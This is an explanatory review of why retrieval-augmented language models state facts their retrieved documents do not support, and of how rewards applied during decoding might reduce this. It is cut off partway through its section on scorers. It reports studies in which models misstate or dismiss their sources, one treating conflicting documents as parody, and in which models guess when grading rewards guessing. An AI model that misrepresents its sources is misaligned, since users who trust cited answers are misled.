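# Unsupported facts in retrieval-augmented generation, and whether rewards applied during decoding can reduce them

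## Retrieved documents, supported statements and how text is generated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model receives them as part of its input before it writes an answer. Legal research services and hospital record systems use RAG. The user can check the answer against these documents, but it can still contain an *unsupported fact*, a factual statement that does not follow from the fetched documents. Many authors call such statements hallucinations, though that word is used for several different things. Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods intended to prevent unsupported facts while the model is writing. A program rates possible continuations by how well the documents support them, and the rating influences which one the model produces.

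Suppose a user asks about Tarnbrook Instruments, an invented company, and the search returns one passage: "Tarnbrook Instruments makes pressure gauges in Leeds. The firm dates from 1987 and has 400 employees." One model answers that the firm dates from 1978, which contradicts the passage in its input. Another answers that Ruth Tarnbrook founded it in 1987. The year is right, but no founder appears in the passage. Ruth Tarnbrook may have founded the company, but nobody can tell from the passage, and a user who trusts the answer because it came with a source has no sign that her name came from somewhere else.

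### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a number that the operator sets.

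Suppose the model has written "The firm dates from" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "1987" with a logit of 4, "1978" with 2, and "the" (as in "the 1980s") with 1. (Many models split a year into two or more tokens, but that doesn't affect the point here.) At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At 0.5 they sharpen to 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%, and at 2 they flatten to 63%, 23% and 14%. At any given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A lead of 2 makes "1987" about 7.4 times as likely as "1978" at temperature 1, whatever logits the other tokens have. Adding a fixed amount to one token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against every other token by a fixed factor, and many methods steer a model during generation by doing this.

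*Decoding* turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the example it would produce the wrong year about one time in nine. The chosen token is then added to the input, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so once "1978" is in the answer, every later token continues a text in which the firm dates from 1978.

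The passage and the model's *stored knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, may both raise a token's score. The formula combines their effects into one number, so the score does not show which source raised it.

### From a question to an answer with sources

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that models relying only on stored knowledge are hard to update and that their statements are hard to trace to a source. They split the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a second network did the same for the question. The retriever multiplied the question's vector with the passage vectors to score each passage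 for relevance, then returned the highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training). BART-large, a generator with 400 million parameters, then took the question joined to a passage as input and generated the answer token by token.

In one of their two versions the next token's probability is

p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) = Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), summed over the retrieved passages z

where x is the question and yᵢ the next token. The generator predicts the next token once for each passage, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to the more relevant passages. The other version assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer and does the averaging over complete answers. Many later systems skip the averaging and place all the passages in one long input, so that each new token depends on the request, all of the *retrieved text* and the answer so far.

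Retrieval helped a good deal. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the better version of RAG gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model using only stored knowledge, which had 11 billion parameters. People who compared 452 pairs of quiz clues judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain BART clue more factual in 7.1%.

Two smaller findings from the same paper bear more directly on unsupported facts. First, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues listed this as an advantage over systems that can only copy a phrase from a passage, which would have scored zero. It also means that the system got those answers from somewhere other than the retrieved passages. Second, when the generator began the book title "The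 Sun Also Rises", one passage clearly dominated the prediction, but that dominance faded after the title's first token. The generator then seemed to complete the title without relying on any particular passage. Plain BART, given "The Sun" and no passages, also completed the title.

### Supported statements and true statements

A statement is *supported* if it follows from the retrieved text, whether or not that text is true. A statement can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. Suppose that Ruth Tarnbrook really did found Tarnbrook Instruments in 1987, but that its staff has shrunk to 250 since the passage was written.

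| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "The firm dates from 1987." The passage gives this year, and the year is right. | "The firm has 400 employees." The passage gives this number, but it is out of date. |
| **Unsupported** | "Ruth Tarnbrook founded the firm." She did, but the passage does not name her. | "The firm dates from 1978." The passage gives a different year, and so does history. |

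A reward for support pushes answers towards the top row. It cannot correct the figure of 400 employees, and it penalises the true statement about Ruth Tarnbrook. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know about the company. It matters much less to a doctor who has asked what a patient's record contains, because nobody can tell an unsupported truth from an unsupported falsehood without checking elsewhere.

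Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools and judged their answers on correctness and groundedness, which roughly correspond to the table's columns and rows. One tool, Lexis+ AI, gave the "undue burden" standard from *Casey* as the current test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. If the tool had retrieved an opinion from before *Casey* was overruled, its answer would have been supported but false. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist, so no retrieved text could have supported its answer.

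Tests that grade the overall quality of answers can favour systems that ignore their sources. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a scientific question-answering contest in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned higher official scores than the team's pipeline, which used extra steps to correct retrieval and citations. The order reversed on citation faithfulness, which measures whether the cited documents support the claims attached to them, with the pipeline scoring 0.758 and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.417. The two frontier models had answered mostly from stored knowledge when their input contained noisy documents.

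A model may also depart from a source because the source looks wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet faithfully reported about 99% of documents whose claims agreed with what it had learned, but only 66.7% of documents whose claims conflicted with it. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the figure for conflicting documents fell to 10.3%, and the model often presented the document as parody or a thought experiment. Some of that scepticism might be welcome in a general assistant, but it is an error in a system meant to report what the documents contain.

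### Contradiction and addition

An unsupported fact is either a *contradiction* or an *addition*. A contradiction cannot be true if the retrieved text is true, like the year 1978 in the Tarnbrook example. An addition is compatible with the retrieved text but does not follow from it, like the unnamed founder. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) notes that models frequently produce both even when the relevant text is in their input. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses this distinction to grade clinical reasoning. A judge model splits the reasoning into single-fact claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or not in context.

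Contradictions can be very small. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted and found five wrong. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Another listed a Class IIa recommendation as Class I, the strongest grade. A fourth added genotypes to a rule about which patients could safely exercise, contradicting the guideline's narrower rule. The experts found no invented clinical content among the 100 claims.

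*CuraView* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Its detector flagged 45 errors in 154 sentences of hospital discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and classed 38 of those errors as invented facts. This is a screening estimate for 25 patients that no doctor checked. The results may differ because the cardiology experts saw only errors that a checker had missed, and a checker presumably catches an invented diagnosis more easily than a threshold that is off by five beats.

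Additions are also harder to identify than contradictions, both for people and for programs that score support automatically. A checker can show a contradiction by finding the one sentence that conflicts with the claim, but must go through all of the retrieved text to confirm that nothing in it supports an addition.

### How often current systems fail

Supplying reference text reduces errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compared the same system with and without reference material on 213 prescriptions. Reviewers found hallucinated advice on 42 prescriptions when the model worked from stored knowledge alone and on 10 when it also had reference text. Eight of those 10 errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

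The best-known study of commercial products tested legal research tools. Magesh and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) wrote and preregistered more than 200 queries, ran them through Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a claim. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, though some vendors had advertised hallucination-free citations or said their products avoided the problem. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, either refusals or answers without proper sources, to more than 60%. Because the definition counts any incorrect information, some of the hallucinated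 answers may have accurately repeated a bad source. The tools may also have changed in the two years since.

In a more recent preprint, posted in August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, which summarises patient records across a system of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers broke 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinated, or about seven per summary on average. The detector had agreed with doctors on 96.95% of units in a validation set of only five summaries. The tool had also drawn on an average of just 5.8% of each patient's available notes, a failure that greater faithfulness to the input would not fix.

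Stanford (2026) reported more encouraging results from a small pilot at Sequoia Hospital, where a tool for writing discharge summaries made only rare errors.

FACTS Grounding is the most widely cited test for frontier models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needed a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. An answer fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or dodges the request. In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (62.1%). Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test even though it was much better at recalling facts without documents (76.4% against 63.2%). In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, put GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%, which means it still failed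 on nearly a quarter of the requests.

### Why the rates do not line up

These percentages are not a reliable way to rank systems, because the same model can have very different failure rates on different tests. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and counts a summary as hallucinated when its own detector scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of articles there, and on 31% of requests in FACTS Grounding. The gap is wider for GPT-4.1. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 11.94% for it, but its FACTS Grounding score of 45.6% means it failed on more than half of requests. Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate and limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length. FACTS Grounding calls for long answers and counts evasion as failure, so not all of its failures are unsupported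 facts.

A hallucination rate can depend more on the unit counted than on which model is tested. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a rate of 1.47% from Asgari and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The second rate is nearly thirty times the first, but it is a share of summaries rather than sentences. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one error.

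An extreme case comes from *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It rated 2,989 answers by a large Qwen model under two rules. The rate of unfaithful answers was 0.97% when only those that a second judge confirmed as contradictions or unsupported additions were counted, and 96.0% under an extrapolation meant to correct the judge's errors. Qwen was the most faithful model in the comparison under the first rule and the least faithful under the second, which the paper attributes to the length of Qwen's answers.

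Studies also use different judges. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports average faithfulness above 0.96 for six versions of a pipeline built on GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.1 itself as the judge. Cheng and colleagues used two judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own output. Each judge still agreed with human raters on only 72% to 76% of 320 test answers.

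*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on 32,000 tokens of material and took each model's best result across temperatures and hardware. Fabrication rates ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 49.50% for Llama 3.1 70B, and only seven models stayed below 10%. For most models, the rate rose with more text. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses questions about people and things that don't appear in the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. GLM-4.6's fabrication rate on these questions rose from 10.2% at a shorter text length to 78.6% at a longer one. Such a rate is weak evidence of how often a model would misreport a document that does contain the answer.

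No single number therefore describes how often RAG systems produce unsupported facts. But rates from the same test, scored by the same rule, can show whether a change to a system helps, which is the comparison an experiment on decoding needs.

In many of these tests, the input already contained the text needed to get the fact right. The model in the Tarnbrook example gave "1987" a probability of 84% and could still write "1978". This suggests intervening during decoding and leaving the language model itself, called the *base model*, unchanged. A *scorer*, which is a program or a second model, assigns each possible continuation a number, the *reward*, based on how well it agrees with the retrieved text. The decoding procedure then favours continuations with higher rewards. The question is whether such rewards can keep an answer within the evidence the model has been given, and how much less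 useful this makes the answer.

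## Why a model departs from text it has been given

A model can have the right passage in its input and still score the wrong fact higher because of how it computes scores. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token position, the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model rescales the total at the newest position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

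Two kinds of component add to the residual stream in each layer:

after attention = before the layer + sum of the attention heads' outputs

after the layer = after attention + the feed-forward network's output

An *attention head* gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in the weighted average of those tokens' vectors. The passage can affect the answer only through attention, because no other component moves information from one position to another. In some heads, called *copying heads*, putting weight on a token raises that token's logit. A copying head that puts most of its weight on "1987" in the Tarnbrook passage makes "1987" more likely to be the next token.

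A *feed-forward network* works on one position at a time. It compares the vector x at that position with thousands of patterns kᵢ that training has fixed, and for each pattern that matches it adds an associated vector vᵢ:

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Many researchers believe that much of a model's knowledge is stored in the key-value pairs of its feed-forward networks. If the training data described a similarly named firm from 1978, a feed-forward network could raise the score of "1978" whatever the retrieved passage contains.

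Nothing in this design gives the passage priority. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) points out that all the input tokens enter as one flat sequence, with no explicit marker of where each came from. An instruction to use only the passage is also part of that sequence, and how well it works depends on how well training has taught the model to follow it.

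### Measuring the passage against stored knowledge

Because the components add their outputs together, researchers can estimate what each contributed. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) did this for unsupported facts in RAG. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 1,024 attention heads, and RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, news summaries and descriptions of structured data in which people have marked the unsupported parts. They computed two scores for each token of an answer.

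The *external context score* estimates how much a head's reading of the passage shows up in the answer. For a given head, Sun and colleagues took the 10% of passage tokens with the most weight, averaged their final-layer vectors to get e, and compared e with the final-layer vector xₙ of the current token:

E = cos(e, xₙ)

The cosine is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a high score means the answer resembles the text the head attended to.

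The *parametric knowledge score* estimates how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate vector, which gives the next-token probabilities q the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The score is the distance between the probabilities before and after the network:

P = JSD(q(x before), q(x after))

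The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It is symmetric, so a feed-forward network gets a high score whether it changes a prediction from "1987" to "1978" or from "1978" to "1987". The score therefore measures the size of a change, and treating it as a measure of stored knowledge depends on the theory that feed-forward networks store knowledge.

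Averaged over whole answers, the external context score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers. The heads whose scores tracked hallucination most closely also tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41 and 0.46 on two versions of the comparison). Almost every head showed the difference in context scores, which suggests that the score partly reflects the simple resemblance between a supported answer and its source.

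To test for causes, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. As a control, they did the same to neighbouring heads in the same layers and to feed-forward networks in adjacent layers. They measured how much each change lowered the probability the model gave to answers that annotators had judged truthful. Changing the copying heads and the late networks lowered it significantly more than changing the controls.

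This experiment used only truthful answers, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. A model evidently relies on its copying heads to produce supported text, and too much feed-forward output can ruin that text. The experiment does not show whether the same components had failed in the hallucinated answers, and nothing like a tenfold amplification happens in normal use.

### Information that the model reads and then loses

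An attention head can contribute to an unsupported fact by putting its weight on the wrong part of the passage. It can also attend to the right part, but the information fades before the final prediction. Sun and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They took answers in which Llama-2-7B-chat had hallucinated, divided each source into short spans, and found the span that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported words. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span contained the information that exposed the error.

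So the model had usually been attending to the right part of the text. Sun and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that other heads, which earlier research found to suppress copying, may cancel the information before it reaches the output. The figure is rough, since it depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and a span can contain the relevant sentence without the heads having extracted the relevant word. It still matters for decoding, because information that entered the computation and was then overridden may have left the supported token ranked second or third, whereas information that never entered cannot affect the logits.

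Sun and colleagues also looked at questions that the model could answer correctly without documents. Compared with hallucinated answers, the copying heads had higher context scores on these questions, and the feed-forward networks changed the predictions less. Stored knowledge seems to do no harm when it agrees with the passage, and problems seem to arise when it is missing or different.

Sun and colleagues built a detector that adds up the parametric knowledge scores of selected feed-forward networks and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads, each with a fitted coefficient. On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, a version that scores larger chunks of text ranked a hallucinated answer above a truthful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best rival method and 50% for guessing. The two scores evidently help predict hallucination, but they leave much of it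 unexplained.

They also built a correction method called AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), which computes the detector's score for each token as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, AARF scales up the copying heads and scales down the late feed-forward networks, multiplying them by 5 and 0.2 respectively in the RAGTruth experiments. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than ordinary ones. Like reward-guided decoding, AARF acts during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it changes the calculation inside the network, so it needs access to the internal vectors and a prior search for the right heads, whereas a reward can be applied to the logits or the finished text.

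### Does the account hold for other models?

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3-0.6b, a much smaller model from a different family, using questions about company financial reports. They found both main patterns again, with every head having a higher context score in truthful answers and the later feed-forward networks changing the predictions more in hallucinated ones. They did not reproduce the link to copying heads, as they found no correlation between a head's tendency to copy and its context score. They therefore used all the heads instead of selecting copying heads.

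One of their results complicates a causal reading of Qwen's two internal scores. A classifier they trained on those scores detected unsupported answers by GPT-4.1 mini about as well as it detected Qwen's own. Qwen processed each question, source and answer, and the classifier used the resulting internal scores. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 75.4 on GPT-4.1 mini's answers and 74.7 on Qwen's. Qwen's feed-forward networks cannot have caused GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes, so at least part of what the internal scores measure must be a mismatch between answer and source that would appear in any model processing the pair.

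Earlier researchers hid a sentence in a long text, observed which attention heads copied it, and found a small group that they called retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that describing these heads as a fixed set does not fully explain how a model shifts its attention from one generated token to the next. If the useful heads change as the model generates its answer, a method that always amplifies the same few will sometimes amplify the wrong ones.

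The role of feed-forward networks is less certain still. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote paper reviewing her group's work, Augenstein (2025) reports that the group could remove most of the neurons in these networks without significantly changing a model's predictions. She takes this to contradict the assumption that the networks store most of a model's knowledge, and suggests that attention weights may hold much of it. Her group also found that sharp conflicts between retrieved text and stored knowledge are rare in realistic data, and that artificial test sets exaggerate them. Competition between the two sources may therefore explain a model's behaviour better in laboratory examples than in everyday use.

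Some evidence supports the explanation that stored knowledge interferes with a model's use of the source text. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared the internal states of ordinary models with those of CopyPasteLLM, a version that stays closer to its source. The states associated with the source text hardly differed, while those associated with stored knowledge had shifted substantially. The paper concludes that the improvement came from suppressing stored knowledge and had little to do with representing the source better. Because the comparison relies on projections of the models' states onto a few dimensions, it can suggest this explanation but not establish it.

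The most direct causal test comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they isolated the part of each attention update that comes from the tokens of the relevant evidence, then removed, weakened or amplified it to see how the output changed. When a model had stated a fact correctly from the evidence, it still did so in only 10% to 17% of cases after they removed that part.

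They also tested real errors by taking answers from RAGTruth, cutting each one off just before an unsupported fact, and letting the three models continue with greedy decoding. The models produced the supported fact about 62% of the time. Without the evidence's contribution, that fell to between 8% and 14%. RAGTruth is older than Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, so those two were continuing text that another model had begun, and part of the 62% may reflect the change of model. But the drop shows that most of the supported facts depended on the evidence.

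Chen and colleagues then amplified the evidence's contribution in cases where the models still chose the wrong token. Amplifying it to four times its strength raised the share of continuations that stated the supported fact from 28.8% to 57.5%. A random change of the same size did not help. They interpret this to mean that a model can represent the evidence internally without the evidence determining the output. The output depends on how strong the evidence's contribution is compared with the competing token's lead.

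This agrees well with the 77.5% result from Llama-2 and extends the finding to three newer models by a better method. It gives less support to the idea that feed-forward networks push the output away from the passage. When Chen and colleagues weakened the feed-forward updates, the models also favored the supported token less. In Qwen and Mistral, the effect was nearly as large as when they weakened attention. Feed-forward networks apparently help carry evidence forward as well as adding stored knowledge to it.

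The attention part of the account therefore holds beyond small Llama models, but the evidence against late feed-forward networks is still largely correlational. All these experiments need access to a model's internal vectors, so they used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models make better use of supplied text on average, according to Augenstein, and nobody has published a comparable test on the strongest commercial systems. In their review of RAG, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise write that it is unclear how models resolve conflicts between retrieved text and stored knowledge.

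### How one error leads to others

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an error can lead to more errors later in the answer. If a model has wrongly written that Ruth Tarnbrook founded the firm, a fluent next sentence might describe her career, although the passage contains no information about it. Researchers call this *snowballing*.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in long answers that models wrote without any documents. He split the answers into individual claims and had a Claude model check them by web search. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the factor was 1.71. After a supported claim, 29% of the larger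 model's claims were unsupported, against 74% for the smallest model. The factor of 1.71 implies that the larger model's rate rose to about 50% after an unsupported claim.

Hard topics could produce the same pattern, because a model that knows little about a subject will make several mistakes in a row. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. He also used a stronger model, after a first unsupported claim, to identify tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually, and made those tokens less likely while holding the average disagreement constant. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. A practical system would not normally have a stronger model running alongside, and Chakrabarti presents these reductions as an upper limit. They still suggest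 that the errors that follow a mistake are partly avoidable.

Chakrabarti's measurements also explain why a model's own uncertainty is a poor way to detect unsupported claims. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens, jumps when the first unsupported claim begins but halves within a single token. The disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. By the second false claim the model again looks confident, so a reward that depends on confidence would mostly miss such errors. He concludes that detectors need an outside reference, and in RAG the retrieved text can serve as one.

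Chakrabarti did not study answers based on sources, and a source passage in the input might limit snowballing by giving the model text to return to after an error. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Nie and colleagues gave small reasoning models a news article and a question, then checked whether the article supported the final answer and the reasoning written before it. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the article supported 67.4% of the final answers, but only 6% of the reasoning texts had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. When Nie and colleagues counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of the texts had no unsupported steps.

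Many early errors therefore never reached the answer, but they were not harmless. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions around the unsupported steps behind correct answers, and the DeepSeek model failed on 59.5% of them. That rate is higher than users would encounter, because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. It still indicates that the unsupported steps often reflected a real misreading of the article that the original question had not exposed.

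### Why a model guesses when it could decline

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides hallucinations into two types. A *semantic illusion* is an error a model makes even though it answers an equivalent question correctly. A *confabulation* fills a gap in what the model knows. Many of the errors described above resemble semantic illusions, because the evidence was in the text and a slightly different calculation would have used it. The invented founder of Tarnbrook Instruments is closer to a confabulation, because the passage does not name a founder and the only supported reply is to say so.

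*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way developers train and grade models discourages that reply. During the first stage of training, a model learns to produce likely text, and the paper shows mathematically that this would lead to some errors even if the training data contained none. Later training and most benchmarks then tend to reward correct answers without giving credit for declining. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never worse than declining. If the grader instead deducts c points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when

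p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

A model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the deduction for a wrong answer is 1 point, and more than 75% sure when the deduction is 3 points.

In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a date and told to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This clearly illustrates guessing, but isolating the cause would require training the same model under two different grading rules. Nie and colleagues came closer to this by training small models with a reward for the final answer alone. The reasoning that led up to the answer became less faithful to the source, since a correct guess earned as much as a correct reading.

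The same incentive to guess exists in RAG. FACTS Grounding counts evasion as failure, so a wrong guess scores no lower than an evasive answer. This incentive may also help explain why some models so often invent answers about people who are not mentioned in the documents.

### Evidence that gets lost in long inputs

A longer input makes it harder for a single passage to affect the answer, partly because of how attention heads assign weight. A head turns raw scores into weights with softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. If the one relevant token scores 4 points above every other, it receives about 35% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 0.5% among 10,000. Heads can learn to produce much larger gaps, which is why models can often find one sentence in a very long document. But every added passage takes some weight from the relevant one, and passages that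 resemble it take the most.

The position of the evidence in the input matters, as well as the input's total length. Wang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024) for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model may do worse when useful information sits in the middle of the input, surrounded by irrelevant material. Augenstein reports that models were also less faithful to long documents in her group's experiments with real retrieved text, where no experimenter had arranged the evidence. Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama-2, the attention heads had concentrated on the wrong span in 22.5% of the hallucinations. This gives a rough idea of how often a model overlooks evidence altogether, though Llama-2 is an old model and the sources were fairly short.

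Some questions need evidence from many places at once. *Realize What Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, failed to identify the victims in *Dracula*, both from stored knowledge and with the entire novel in its input. A correct answer had to give the right number and name them individually: nine people aboard the ship *Demeter*, plus Mrs Westenra, Mr Swales, Lucy and Renfield. This is only one question, and it doesn't show whether the position of the evidence in the input matters, but it illustrates a failure that no single sentence in the source would correct.

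Chen and colleagues studied a smaller version of this problem using questions that require two passages, one to identify an intermediate person or thing and another to supply the final fact. Removing either passage weakened the model's preference for the right answer. When the model chose the answer token, though, almost all the direct influence came from the passage with the final fact, so the other passage must have had its effect earlier in the computation. If the model misses the intermediate link, it may have no particular preference for the right name by the time it answers.

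A RAG system has to flatten a table or graph into a sequence of tokens before a model can read it. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) argues that this weakens the relations between entries and may let the model's stored knowledge outweigh the source. Wrong or misleading documents can also lead to false answers, but in that case the model is following its input.

### When the supported token is still within reach

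Reward-guided decoding can only choose among the base model's candidate continuations. A small reward will put the supported token first if it is already a close second, but a token with a probability near zero needs a very large reward. Many methods never consider such a token because they score only the most likely candidates.

Chen and colleagues measured the distance directly. Their margin is the log-probability of the supported token minus that of its strongest competitor:

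m = log p(supported token) − log p(best other token)

At a temperature of 1, this equals the difference between the two logits, so it is the amount a reward would have to add. In the Tarnbrook example, "1987" has a margin of +2. For facts that the models got right in Chen and colleagues' main test, the typical margin was between +8 and +10, which makes the supported token thousands of times as likely as any other. For the real RAGTruth errors that persisted when the models continued the text, the margin was about −5.4, which makes the wrong token about 220 times as likely as the supported one. If the wrong token had a probability of 90%, the supported token would have about 0.4%. Sampling would seldom produce the supported token, but it could easily be among the ten or twenty most likely tokens.

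These persistent failures were the harder cases. In about 62% of the restarts, the models had produced the supported fact without help. So when a model has read the right text but not followed it, the supported token is often already ranked first, or close enough that a moderate reward could put it there. Rewards applied during decoding have the best chance of working in this situation, and the 77.5% figure suggests that it is common.

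The decisive token may also come before the fact. When Chen and colleagues removed the evidence's contribution from supported answers, the wording first changed before the factual value in 84% to 87% of cases, typically six to eight tokens earlier. At those points the median margin between the two leading tokens was 0.6, which means that one was less than twice as likely as the other. A small reward could therefore change how the sentence continues. But the words at such a point are often neutral. "The firm, which" and "The firm was" are both compatible with the Tarnbrook passage, so a scorer would have to predict how each would continue.

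Snowballing makes the timing of a correction more important. Before the first error, the supported token may be quite likely. Once the model has written "The firm was founded by", almost every probable next token begins a name, and the passage supports none of these names, so favouring one over another cannot help. The decoder has to go back to an earlier point, or rate several complete sentences and discard the bad ones. Chakrabarti's intervention gives some reason to continue even when the error stays in the text, because later claims can still improve.

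If a passage about a firm does not name its founder, a model may guess. The supported continuation is something like "The passage does not name the founder", but its first token has to compete with the opening of a confident answer. If training has made refusals rare, that token may be far down the list of candidates. A reward can raise it only if the scorer gives credit for correctly saying that the information is missing. A scorer that only checks factual claims might give the refusal no credit, because it makes no claim about the firm.

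Rewards during decoding are least likely to help when the model has overlooked the evidence. If no attention head has picked up the relevant sentence, the passage adds nothing to the supported token's logit, and the token is a likely candidate only if stored knowledge or the surrounding words suggest it. A separate scorer that finds the sentence could still favour the token, provided it is among the decoder's candidates. But a scorer that reads the same long input may miss the sentence too, and would then penalise the supported answer as if the model had invented it.

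## How a program judges whether a statement is supported

Researchers have built scorers, which rate how well the retrieved text supports a statement, from measures of similarity, from entailment classifiers, from procedures that check an answer one fact at a time, and from language models that act as judges or reward models. The Tarnbrook passage shows how they differ: "Tarnbrook Instruments makes pressure gauges in Leeds. The firm dates from 1987 and has 400 employees." Consider three sentences that a model might write from it:

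- Supported: "The firm makes pressure gauges and dates from 1987."
- Changed year: "The firm makes pressure gauges and dates from 1978."
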